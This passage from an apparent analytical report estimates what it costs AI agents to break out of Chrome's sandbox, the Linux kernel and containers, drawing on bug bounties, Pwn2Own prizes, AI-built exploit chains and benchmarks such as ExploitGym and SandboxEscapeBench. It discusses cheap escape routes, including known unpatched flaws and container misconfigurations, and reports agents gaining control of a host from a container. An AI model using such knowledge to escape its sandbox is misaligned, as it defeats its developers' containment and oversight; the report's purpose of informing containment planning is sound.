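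Google used to price the layers separately too. In early 2025, its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $55,000 for a renderer exploit and up to $250,000 for a sandbox escape by an attacker who already controlled the renderer. A researcher who had also broken the renderer could claim both rewards, up to $305,000 in all. The sandbox escape therefore accounted for 82 per cent of Google's maximum reward for a full chain in 2025, compared with 57 per cent at Pwn2Own in 2026.

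Kovacs, in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*, reports that a researcher known as Micky received Google's maximum reward of $250,000 for an escape reported in April 2025. The exploit worked 70 to 80 per cent of the time, which would be enough for an agent that could try again. At Pwn2Own Berlin, Orange Tsai won $175,000 for a full exploit chain against Edge, which is built on the same Chromium code as Chrome. Tsai (2026), in *The Last Proof of Human Craft*, explains that the chain used five bugs and was made entirely without AI. The chain also won a Pwnie, a well-known award among security researchers, so the cash was only part of the reward.

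A contest prize is also worth less to an entrant than the posted amount. Pwn2Own normally pays only the first successful entrant for each target and draws the order at random. If two teams arrive with working chains for Chrome, each can expect half of the $175,000 prize, or $87,500. A team that expects a rival should enter only if its chain costs less than $87,500, so a lack of entrants doesn't show that a chain costs more than $175,000.

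### XBOW's six days in August

The best record of the effort needed to build a full Chrome chain comes from XBOW, a security firm. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January 2026 and that its first chain took two months. The chain that won the reward took six days, from 2 to 7 August. It used three flaws to cross both of Chrome's barriers and run code on a Windows computer, and the user only had to load a page. Google fixed the flaws and paid $250,000, its first award of that size for a full chain under rules introduced in April.

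XBOW's AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The company estimated from its usage logs that the AI charges for the six days were roughly $40,000. This covered several parallel campaigns, each with a limited goal, such as searching broadly for flaws or escaping the renderer. XBOW had decided not to ask one agent to produce the whole exploit. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested hypotheses and developed the stages of the exploit. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join.

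The sum also covered backup routes, and XBOW needed one because Google already knew about a flaw that one version of the chain relied on. Google pays only for flaws it doesn't know about, so the researchers had to swap in a different part. An escaping agent could have used the known flaw until the fix arrived, so in that respect earning the reward is harder than escaping.

The reward was easier to earn in another respect, because the agents had expert help. The Hacker News reports that one researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the awarded exploit chain with them. A contained agent would have to choose its own targets and notice its own mistakes.

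### Reward and cost before and after AI

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed about six to nine months to develop a full Chrome exploit chain. To compare that with the reward, we assume that one exploit developer costs an employer $300,000 a year including overheads, or $25,000 a month. The labour figures below depend on this assumption.

| Full chain | People and time | Labour | AI charges | Total | Left over from $250,000 |
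|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, low estimate | 4 people, 6 months | $600,000 | none | $600,000 | –$350,000 |
| Before AI, high estimate | 4 people, 9 months | $900,000 | none | $900,000 | –$650,000 |
| XBOW, August 2026 | 1 person, 6 days | about $7,000 | about $40,000 | about $47,000 | about $203,000 |

The $250,000 reward would once have covered less than half the cost of a chain and is now about five times the cost. This result depends little on the assumed annual cost of each team member. That figure would have to be $125,000 or less for the reward to cover even the low estimate of the earlier cost, and about $83,000 or less to cover the high estimate. If four people had worked on the August chain for all six days, its total cost would be only about $69,000.

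The estimate of the old cost is more doubtful, because it is one researcher's judgement and XBOW benefits from a dramatic contrast between the old and new costs. The cheapest capable attacker may have cost much less than a salaried team of four. Micky and Tsai both collected large payments for work of this kind, and both results can be explained without an AI agent. So the reward was probably too low for a company that had to pay salaries, but perhaps not for a few exceptional individuals.

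The $47,000 is what another chain cost a team that had already learned how to build one, so it leaves out the months of preparation. XBOW's first chain took two months. At the assumed rate, labour for that chain would have cost $50,000 for one person or $200,000 for four, before any AI charges. If one person had worked full time from the start of January to 7 August, labour alone would have cost roughly $180,000. With the AI charges for August and the earlier work added, XBOW may have spent about as much as it won.

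The relevant figure for containment depends on where that learning ended up. If it is mainly the experience of XBOW's staff, an agent in a sandbox can't use it, and its costs would be closer to those of the first chain. If it is mostly in how the work was divided up and checked, anyone can give an agent similar instructions, and a better model may not need them. XBOW's two chains don't show which is the case, because the model, the tools and the staff's experience could all have contributed to the improvement.

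Either way, the reward did not follow the change in cost. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the spring revision left the full-chain reward at $250,000, while the table's figures show the cost of a chain falling by a factor of 13 to 19. In August, a developer who used the reward to estimate the cost of breaking Chrome would have overestimated it about fivefold.

Schechter's proposal to treat an unclaimed reward as a lower bound on an exploit's cost works poorly here too. An exploit takes time to build and Google takes time to confirm it, so a reward can remain unclaimed for months after the cost has dropped below it. Nobody earned the $250,000 under the April rules until XBOW's August chain, so an observer using this method in July could have concluded that a chain cost more than $250,000.

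### What it costs to find one flaw

About 85 per cent of the August total was AI charges, so the cost of a chain now depends heavily on what a given amount of AI work costs. The security firm Xint has measured how that changed for one small part of the job. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the company gave generally available models the task of finding a critical flaw in V8 that wasn't in their training data. In the first test, the best model ran for 25 hours and used $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found the flaw for $43, and in September one of seven models found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. (Xint dates the first test to May in one place and to eight months before the latest one in another, so only the tenfold drop between July and September has a clear time span.)

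These figures are for finding a flaw, and turning it into a working exploit may take most of the work. Google's 2025 rules give a rough idea of the gap. For a flaw that led out of the sandbox, Google paid up to $25,000 for a basic report showing that the flaw existed. It paid up to $90,000 if the report showed that an attacker could write chosen data to chosen places in memory, and $250,000 for a demonstration that ran the attacker's code. A flaw in V8 also gets an attacker no further than the first of Chrome's barriers.

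A second reason not to use $4.24 in an estimate of the cost to break is that Xint knew there was a flaw to find, so the figure excludes failed searches. If, hypothetically, only one search in a hundred succeeded, the expected cost of finding a flaw would be $424. Xint also sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in alarming figures. Even so, a repeated test of the same flaw is better evidence of a trend than prices for different flaws in different years.

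Cheap flaws do matter to anyone running an old copy of the browser. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes how Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron targeted the outdated version of Chromium inside the chat program Discord. The exploit took about a week, $2,283 in AI charges and some 20 hours of human guidance. At the rate assumed above, the guidance adds about $3,000, for a total of roughly $5,300, or about a ninth of XBOW's cost for an up-to-date Chrome. Many other programs include a copy of Chromium, and a tool that lets an agent browse the web may be one of them. The $250,000 reward doesn't measure the strength of such a copy if the program's maker is slow to update it.

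### From partial exploits to Anthropic's full chain

Other results from 2026 suggest that XBOW's chain was not a fluke. Early that year, Anthropic described an exploit that its model Claude had written for a browser flaw. The exploit worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's security features, and the company wrote that Claude wasn't yet producing full chains.

Between April and early June, a team at the security firm Calif chained five flaws to get from V8 to Chrome's GPU process, which handles graphics and has more privileges than the renderer. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* puts the effort at three months of part-time work from first discovery to complete exploit, most of it done with a mixture of AI tools. Google paid $117,000 in rewards. If two people had each spent half their time on it for three months, the labour would have cost $75,000 at the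 assumed rate, leaving $42,000 of the rewards to cover AI charges.

In July, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 Sol had built a complete renderer exploit for a recent version of Chrome with "limited nudges". Such an exploit corresponds to the $75,000 tier at Pwn2Own. XBOW's full chain followed within weeks.

In October, Anthropic published results from an unreleased research model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes five exploits, all built in the lab against flaws Anthropic had reported to the makers. The Chrome exploit combined four flaws and ran code outside the sandbox on a Mac after one visit to a web page. The other four read a Safari user's data from other websites, copied data from a locked Android phone, crashed a Windows server over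 the network, and ran commands with full control of a Linux server.

Anthropic says the work took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but it gives no cost and no breakdown of what people did at each step, so the Chrome chain can't be added to the table above. The chain does weaken the case for treating XBOW's reliance on human direction as a lasting obstacle. In August a researcher still chose the targets and decided which parts to combine, but two months later a model found the separate flaws and combined them itself.

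Anthropic also reported 62 critical or high-severity Chrome flaws that Google had fixed by version 156, including 13 sandbox escapes. Under the 2025 rules, 13 escapes with working exploits could have earned up to $3.25 million, though not all of them would have qualified for the maximum. Google paid just over $3.7 million to more than 100 researchers for all Chrome reports in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Google couldn't have sustained a reward scheme designed for rare, expensive discoveries if many contributors had reported that many escapes.

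No such payments appear in the public record. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), which announced Chrome 156 on 20 October, lists six critical flaws first. Google credits four to the Anthropic researcher Xinyang Ge, one of them "assisted by Claude", and another to OpenAI's Codex Security. The entry for each lists the reward as "N/A". The developers of the most capable models may now be among the cheapest producers of Chrome exploits, but they don't have to sell any, so someone who follows only the rewards would miss them.

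The same update contained 353 security fixes. Each one removes a flaw that an attacker might have used, so a chain for Chrome 156 may cost more than one for the version XBOW attacked, at least with the same model. But next month's attacker will probably have a better model. An estimate of the cost of breaking Chrome should therefore give the dates of both the browser version and the model. Nobody has yet published a series of full-chain costs that would show which is improving faster.

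### Why Google cut its other rewards

In the April revision, Google reduced the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome to $500, with multipliers for flaws that were easier to reach or exploit. SecurityWeek reports that researchers pointed out some rewards were now a tenth of their previous value. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google also phased out bonuses it had introduced the year before.

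Google said it wanted short reports with concrete proof that a bug existed, because AI had made it "effortless to produce lengthy, detailed write-ups" and Google's own tools could increasingly explain flaws and suggest fixes. Chrome itself had not suddenly become ten times easier to break.

A payer's costs include checking every report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a report takes $300 of an engineer's time, and one report in four describes a real flaw that Google doesn't already know about. Each useful report then costs Google $1,200 in checking, plus the reward. If a flood of AI-written reports lowers the share to one in twenty, checking costs $6,000 per useful report. If Google were willing to spend $8,000 in total on each useful report, it could offer a reward of $6,800 before the flood and $2,000 after it. The reward would fall by about 70 per cent even if each flaw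 took as much work to find as before.

Google's own AI tools would also push rewards down. Google already warned in its 2025 rules that it would probably not pay for a report of a flaw it would have fixed anyway. The more flaws Google finds itself, the less an outside report is worth. If flaws do become cheaper to find, Google can also attract reports with smaller rewards. Of the three causes of a lower reward, only this last one would be evidence about cost, and outside observers can't tell which cause is responsible.

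Google's next change shows why a single reward would be an unreliable measure of strength. On 13 October 2026, Google raised the base reward to $2,000. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the change as focused on complex memory-safety flaws. If the base reward measured strength, Chrome would have become four times stronger that day, one week before Google shipped 353 security fixes.

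The reversal was far from complete, as shown by comparing the 2025 rules with the October 2026 amounts reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). In the table below, a controlled write means that an attacker can put chosen data at a chosen place in memory, which is often a large step towards a working exploit.

| What the researcher demonstrates | Early 2025 | October 2026 |
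|---|---|---|
| Controlled write in the renderer | up to $50,000 | up to $8,000 |
| Controlled write in the GPU or network process | up to $70,000 | up to $20,000 |
| Controlled write in the browser process | up to $90,000 | up to $20,000 |
| Full chain | up to $305,000 | up to $250,000 |

Google cut the rewards for partial results by 71 to 84 per cent but the reward for a full chain by only 18 per cent. A plausible reason is that partial results cost more to check. An engineer may need hours to confirm a claim about memory corruption, while a full chain that opens the calculator program on a test machine needs little further checking. Google now also pays a flat $5,000 for flaws in V8's inner sandbox. An agent running JavaScript would have to cross that barrier, but $5,000 for a report is a poor estimate of what crossing it costs.

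Google expected to pay more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid across all its programmes in 2025, even with lower rewards for many individual flaws. That would mean many more valid reports, unless the higher Android maximums announced at the same time account for the increase. The number of valid reports may be better evidence of falling costs than the price of any one report.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped accepting new reports because of the influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Software that relied on the program lost its posted price for flaws at a time when they were becoming easier to find.

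## The Linux kernel: contest rewards and exploits at $1,279 each

The shared kernel, rather than a browser sandbox, confines an agent in a Linux container, so one kernel exploit can put the host and all its other containers at risk. SecurityWeek reports that in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI environment used a known kernel flaw to act outside a container and gain full control of the host.

Some kernel exploits don't work from inside a container, because whoever sets up the container can block some of the requests that programs make to the kernel and withhold permissions that an ordinary user would have. An AI system from the security firm Theori found Copy Fail, a kernel flaw from 2026, in about an hour from a single prompt, and one short exploit for it worked on four major Linux distributions. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, put sandboxes for AI-written code in its highest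 risk group for the flaw and recommended moving them to microVMs or gVisor. But it advised that operators whose containers already blocked the affected kernel feature could install the fix on their normal schedule. The price of a kernel exploit is therefore the price of escaping a particular container only if the exploit works from inside it.

### What Google pays for a kernel exploit

In Google's kernelCTF contest, researchers attack test machines running particular versions of Linux and retrieve a secret value to prove they succeeded. The amounts below come from rules that Google wrote when Linux 6.1 was the contest's newest long-term version, probably around the end of 2023. Google changed its Chrome rewards twice in 2026 and may have changed these too.

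Two kernel features, user namespaces and io_uring, affect the reward. User namespaces let an ordinary program act as an administrator within its own private environment, so it can reach more of the kernel's code. The io_uring feature speeds up reading and writing data.

| What the researcher demonstrates | Reward |
|---|---|
| Exploit for the newest long-term kernel, with io_uring turned off | $21,337 |
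| The same exploit works in at least 90 per cent of runs | $10,000 extra |
| It works without user namespaces | $20,000 extra |
| It uses a zero-day | $20,000 extra |
| Exploit for the kernel used in Google's container hosting, without user namespaces or io_uring | $21,000 |
| Exploit for that kernel using either feature | $10,500 |

Google pays $71,337 for an exploit that meets every condition for the newest kernel. It also pays for getting past its experimental defences and for new exploitation techniques. When Google launched kernelCTF in 2023, the maximum reward for a single submission was $133,337.

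Only the first successful submission for each version of the newest kernel earns the reward, and Google moves to a new version every two to four weeks on average. That allows 13 to 26 rewards a year for this target, however many people have working exploits. As at Pwn2Own, a researcher who expects rivals should value the reward at less than its posted amount. Google pays only after the researcher has published the exploit, and no sooner than 30 days after the flaw becomes public, so anyone who enters gives up the chance to sell the exploit privately.

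These conditions make the reward a poor guide to how many exploits people could supply. Results from the contest's predecessor, which began in 2020, are slightly more informative. Google had paid out $1.8 million by the time kernelCTF replaced it. No submission could earn more than $133,337, so Google must have paid for at least 14, and probably many more, because the maximum was $50,000 in 2021.

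In the predecessor's last year, 60 per cent of submissions exploited io_uring, and so did every submission that got past Google's experimental defences. Google paid around $1 million for io_uring exploits alone and then restricted the feature in its own products. Researchers had found a relatively cheap way through the kernel and kept using it. Most of that year's submissions therefore don't measure the cost to break a machine with io_uring turned off.

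### OpenAI's thirty-hour run

OpenAI instead measured what kernel exploits cost to make. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a pipeline of AI agents that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits and patches for them. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) sets out the stages. Agents first pick parts of the kernel that matter for security and that users with few privileges can reach, then look for flaws there. Other agents try to reproduce each candidate in a sandbox, test whether an attacker could use it and, if so, write a working exploit. The pipeline then generates a patch, and human researchers review the results before reporting them to the kernel's maintainers.

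A run in mid-October used the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Cyber. The run cost $1,213,430 in API charges, the fees a customer would pay to use the model. The last column of the table divides that total by the number of items at each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Total cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | – | $526 |
| Reproduced vulnerabilities | 1,724 | 75% | $704 |
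| Working exploits for local privilege escalation | 948 | 55% | $1,279 |

The agents also wrote exploits for 291 flaws that leak information from the kernel. According to OpenAI, they used at least ten new exploitation techniques. In June, OpenAI had announced only 24 privilege escalation exploits, which an earlier model had found.

Google's base reward of $21,337 is about 17 times OpenAI's average cost per exploit, and the $71,337 for meeting every condition is 56 times the average. At the base rate, 948 exploits would be worth $20.2 million, but the contest gives at most 26 rewards a year for the newest kernel, so collecting on all of them would take more than 36 years. If somebody else had a similar stock, nobody could tell from the contest's payments.

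OpenAI's exploits work on a commonly used Linux distribution, which may leave on features that Google turns off for its contest. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. Those flaws, about 316 of the 948, would not qualify for the $20,000 zero-day bonus, because Google excludes flaws that anyone has disclosed in any form.

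OpenAI's average also differs from an attacker's costs. It includes the cost of generating patches, which an attacker doesn't need, but leaves out the salaries of the people who reviewed the results and the cost of developing the pipeline. Even if adding the missing costs tripled the average, it would be less than a fifth of Google's base reward.

### The first exploit and the thousandth

A contained agent needs only one exploit to escape, so the relevant cost is the cost of finding the first one. The average cost over 948 exploits could differ greatly from that, because a large search spreads some of its costs over all the exploits it finds.

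*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a different operating system, OpenBSD. Anthropic researchers ran the company's model Claude Mythos Preview a thousand times to look for flaws. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. The whole search cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings in all, a number chosen for illustration, the average cost was about $500. "The cost of a flaw" could therefore mean $50, $500 or $20,000. The $50 figure is useless for planning because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

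OpenAI's total can be divided in a similar way. Let *S* be the cost of work that helps with every exploit, such as surveying the kernel's code, and let *m* be the further cost of each exploit. Then

$1,213,430 = *S* + 948*m*,

and the first exploit costs *S* + *m*. If *S* is zero, the first exploit costs the same as the average. If *S* is $200,000, the first costs about $201,000 and each later one costs $1,069. The average is $1,279 in both cases.

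However, an attacker who wants only one exploit can usually avoid most of the shared work by surveying a small part of the kernel and stopping at the first success. In OpenAI's run, 41 per cent of candidates led to a privilege escalation exploit, at $526 per candidate. If the shared work can be scaled down in proportion and candidates succeed independently, checking six gives a 96 per cent chance of at least one exploit for about $3,200. Some exploits also cost less than others, and a good attacker would try the most promising candidates first. An attacker who already has the model and the pipeline would therefore probably pay a few thousand dollars for the first exploit. This estimate excludes the cost of building the pipeline, just as the $40,000 figure for XBOW's Chrome chain excluded the months spent learning how to make one.

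Earlier, in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described two Linux privilege escalation exploits that Mythos Preview had built from known flaws without human help after the first prompt. One took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other needed two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. These amounts cover only turning known flaws into exploits, while OpenAI's similar price of $1,279 per exploit also covers finding the flaw and generating a patch.

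However, these figures can't give a reliable rate of decline. Carlini and colleagues chose the two exploits that best demonstrated what the model could do, so these exploits may have been harder than average. The two companies also set their own API prices, which can differ even when computing costs are the same.

### How defences and settings change the cost

*ExploitGym* is a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, 193 of them in the Linux kernel and the rest in Chrome's V8 engine and ordinary programs. Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave AI agents a description of each vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and asked them to turn it into an exploit within two hours. To succeed, an agent had to obtain a secret value that it could reach only by breaking the security rules. A second AI agent then checked that the exploit used the intended vulnerability.

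With the standard defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. But for the kernel, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview 12, so a model's overall score does not reliably predict how well it will do against a particular layer.

The costs in *ExploitGym* also depend heavily on whether they include failed attempts. GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost an average of $23 each, but accounted for less than a tenth of the total spending. Its attempts on all 898 flaws averaged about $35, for a total of roughly $31,000, or $259 per working exploit.

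| Work measured | Starting point | What the figure includes | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Known kernel flaws | Writing two selected exploits | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 |
| GPT-5.5 in *ExploitGym*, May 2026 | Known flaws of all three types, defences off | Successful and failed attempts | About $259 |
| OpenAI's pipeline, October 2026 | The kernel's source code | Finding flaws, writing exploits, generating patches | $1,279 |

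Wang and colleagues found that turning on standard defences substantially lowered success rates but didn't reduce them to zero. For the kernel, they varied whether it loads at an unpredictable place in memory and whether ordinary programs can use user namespaces.

A lower success rate raises the cost of an exploit even if each attempt costs the same. If an attempt costs $35 and succeeds one time in ten, a working exploit costs $350 on average. A defence that cuts the success rate to one in fifty raises the average to $1,750, which is five times as much but still within almost anyone's budget. These success rates are invented for illustration.

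Google's rules also put a price on one of the same defences, roughly doubling the reward for an exploit that works without user namespaces. The reward rises from $21,337 to $41,337 on the newest kernel, and from $10,500 to $21,000 on the container-hosting kernel if the exploit also avoids io_uring. The doubling may reflect Google's experience of how much harder these exploits are, or it may just be a convenient incentive. *ExploitGym* provides a better type of evidence because it compares attempts on the same flaws with and without the defence.

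A better model can undo the effect of a defence. GPT-5.4 exploited one of the 193 kernel flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 22, while the average cost of an attempt across the whole benchmark rose by 36 per cent. Both results are with defences off, and one success is too few for a precise ratio, but the improvement could easily outweigh the fivefold increase in the invented example. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Cyber had scored 48.5 per cent on *ExploitGym* and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1 per cent. Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May correspond to 17.5 per cent, although the time limits and defences may have been different.

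The time limit matters a good deal. In Anthropic's April test, Mythos Preview chose 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. That is over 20 per cent of the full list, compared with 6 per cent of the kernel flaws in *ExploitGym*. The two exploits with published costs took much longer than the two hours that *ExploitGym* allowed. In Anthropic's test, the model could also get around a difficult flaw by combining it with others, which *ExploitGym* didn't permit. Anthropic's test is closer to the conditions of an agent that works for days inside a sandbox.

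Small differences between machines can also stop an exploit from working. Carlini and colleagues expect that compiling the kernel with different settings would break their two published exploits. Both exploits need a network administration permission that most hardened machines don't grant. Carlini and colleagues mention other exploits of similar complexity that need no special permission, so withholding it wouldn't have been enough to stop the model.

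OpenAI's 948 exploits start from an ordinary user account, and a container may be more restricted. If only one in twenty also worked from inside a particular container, OpenAI's run would have produced about 47 escapes at $25,600 each, slightly more than Google's base reward. An attacker targeting that container would spend less by searching only the kernel code that programs inside it can reach. But this unknown fraction could still change the estimate by a factor of up to twenty, so a developer should test exploits from inside the container that the agent will use.

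### Who can get an exploit at this price

Most people can't buy a kernel exploit for $1,279 in API charges. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical, the highest level of its safety framework, and at first gave access only to selected security customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). The weaker models available to everyone else may also refuse to help. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked every attempt. The published results come from tests run under special access with the filters off.

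The market price could therefore stay high for some time after the cost of producing an exploit has collapsed for a few companies. Freelance researchers without the same access would still need weeks of work and would still set the price that brokers and contests pay.

Restricted access is much less reassuring for containment, because a company that runs its strongest model in a container has already put the capability inside the barrier. The model's safeguards may still stop it from attacking, but the developer shouldn't also count that protection as strength of the kernel. The agent also doesn't pay API charges. It is limited by the computing time the developer allows it and the chance that someone notices what it is doing, so $1,279 is useful mainly as a measure of how much computing an exploit takes.

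### Does the next exploit cost more after 948 fixes?

OpenAI reports that the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly to patch the vulnerabilities. If the patches remove most of the exploitable flaws, the next exploit should cost much more, but removing 948 will hardly change that cost if the kernel contains many thousands.

The flaws already being discussed in public could help settle this. If they are a fair sample of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber could exploit, the share of them that OpenAI's pipeline also found is an estimate of the share it found of all exploitable flaws. If the cost of finding a flaw is also inversely proportional to the number left, fixing all 948 would have the following effect.

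| Share of exploitable flaws the pipeline found | Flaws before the fixes | Flaws left | Average cost of the next exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1,050 | about 105 | $12,800 |
| 50% | about 1,900 | 948 | $2,560 |
| 10% | about 9,500 | about 8,500 | $1,420 |

Fadilpašić's figure is the share of OpenAI's flaws that were already public. Estimating the share needed for the table would also require knowing how many exploitable flaws people were discussing that the pipeline missed. Even then, the estimate would probably overstate how complete the pipeline's search was, because people and the pipeline are both likely to find the easy flaws. The remaining flaws may also be harder to find or exploit, which would push the cost above the table's figures. Still, at a 90 per cent share, the next exploit would have to cost two-thirds more than the table's figure before it reached Google's base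 reward.

An overlap of a third suggests that different searchers are finding many of the same kernel flaws. Ablon and Bogart's rate for zero-days is far lower, at 5.7 per cent a year, though the two rates measure different things. Frequent overlap would help defenders, because fixing a flaw found by one searcher would often take it away from another.

The number of exploitable flaws also depends on the model looking for them. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits and GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 with the same research setup. If maintainers had fixed the flaws behind all 166 before the October run, GPT-6 Cyber could still have exploited at least 782 of the flaws it found. The fixes might have left the older model with almost nothing to exploit, but they would have reduced the newer model's total by at most about a sixth.

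OpenAI could separate the effect of patching from that of better models by running GPT-6 Cyber again on the patched kernel with the same pipeline and budget. If $1.2 million then produced 100 exploits instead of 948, the average cost would have risen to about $12,100 per exploit. Running the next model on both the October kernel and the patched one would show how much of that increase a better model reverses. OpenAI could also check the logs of the first run for signs that the agents were running out of flaws to find. They were probably far from running out if the last $100,000 produced about as many new exploits as the first $100,000, but not if they kept finding the same ones.

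The contest could also supply evidence, though its timing is more useful than its prices. Google introduces a new kernel version every few weeks and publishes a list of submissions. If, after the mass patching, the first valid exploit for each version started taking weeks instead of days, exploits would probably have become harder to make. Researchers might also have lost interest or moved to other targets, so the delay would be convincing only if it lasted through several versions with the rewards unchanged.

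Developers also replenish the supply of vulnerabilities as they add code to the kernel. io_uring, a fairly new component, accounted for most of the exploits researchers submitted in one year. Patches can introduce flaws too, especially when maintainers have to review hundreds at once. Across all software, monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by The Hacker News. Those numbers depend on how hard people and models search as well as how many flaws exist, but they show no sign of the supply running out.

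Each of the 948 patches makes an updated kernel a little harder to break, but it also lowers the cost to break any host that hasn't been restarted with the new version. A published patch points to the flaw it fixes, and Carlini and colleagues report that turning this information into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Mythos Preview did it without help, starting from a flaw's public identifier and the reference number of its fix.

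## Containers: low-cost escapes through known flaws and bad settings

Code can escape a container through a kernel exploit, a flaw in the runtime (the software that starts the container and sets its limits), or a setting that gives the container more access to the host than it needs. An attacker needs only one of these routes and will normally take the cheapest. A container therefore has no single price, because a new flaw in its runtime may be worth $60,000 while a careless setting on the same machine lets code out for a dollar.

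The market covers these routes very unevenly. Buyers pay for exploits against popular software because the same exploit works on many targets. A mistake in one company's configuration has almost no resale value, and the software's maker has no reason to pay for a report of it because there is nothing in the code to fix. Public prices for container escapes are mostly for new flaws, which are usually the most expensive way out.

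### What the contest prizes cover

For Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, Zero Day Initiative offered $60,000 each for exploits of containerd and Docker Engine, two widely used programs for running containers. Entrants had to start inside a container and run code on the host. A separate category included NVIDIA's container toolkit, which lets containers use its GPUs and is therefore common on machines that run AI models.

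*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that a researcher known as chompie, from IBM's X-Force team, won $50,000 for exploiting the toolkit with a single bug. A second team, Interrupt Labs, couldn't get its exploit working in the time allowed. The hours each team worked aren't public, so the prize is only a rough ceiling on what the winning exploit cost, with the usual allowance for publicity and earlier work.

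Attacks entered for the $50,000 toolkit prize had to start from "a crafted container image", so the entrant controlled the files the container started from. An AI agent usually runs in an image that its developer chose. Unless the agent can get its own image started, the $50,000 may be the price of an attack it can't carry out.

The toolkit prize rose from $30,000 in 2025, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin*, to $40,000 in the March 2026 rules and $50,000 by the contest in May. The toolkit probably didn't become 25 per cent harder to break in those last two months.

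The same contest paid chompie $20,000 for a privilege escalation on Red Hat's version of Linux, starting from an ordinary user account. Entrants can win more with a kernel flaw that also works from inside a container. In 2025 the Star Labs team won $60,000 for an escape from Docker Desktop that relied partly on a Linux kernel flaw, according to SecurityWeek. Entrants may use each flaw only once, so anyone whose kernel flaw works from inside a container has good reason to enter it for the larger prize.

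Pwn2Own can pay less for a flaw that the maker already knows about. One entrant in Berlin received $20,000 instead of $40,000 for a working exploit against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic knew of the bug. The contest is meant to reward new discoveries, but an AI agent trying to escape can also use known flaws.

Some container flaws won no prize because the contest was full. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) describes dozens of researchers who released their findings for free after the organisers turned them away. One group had 86 vulnerabilities in products including Docker and NVIDIA software.

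### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, provides much better evidence on the cheap routes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scenarios, each a container with a deliberate weakness for which a working exploit already exists. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration (the software that manages containers across many machines), eight are in the runtime or its settings, and six are at the level of the host's kernel.

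Each container runs inside a virtual machine that serves as the host. The agent succeeds if it reads a secret string from a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that escapes is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known flaws, so the test doesn't put real systems at risk. The agent has a command line and knows that its task is to escape, but not which weakness is present. It can't search the web, and nobody is monitoring it.

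An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete it, and two others checked the ratings. Level 1 takes under ten minutes and level 5 takes one to two hours. Every model had five attempts at each scenario. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for seven of the models. A token is a unit of text, usually part of a word, that a model reads or writes.

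| Model | Token limit per attempt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
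| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

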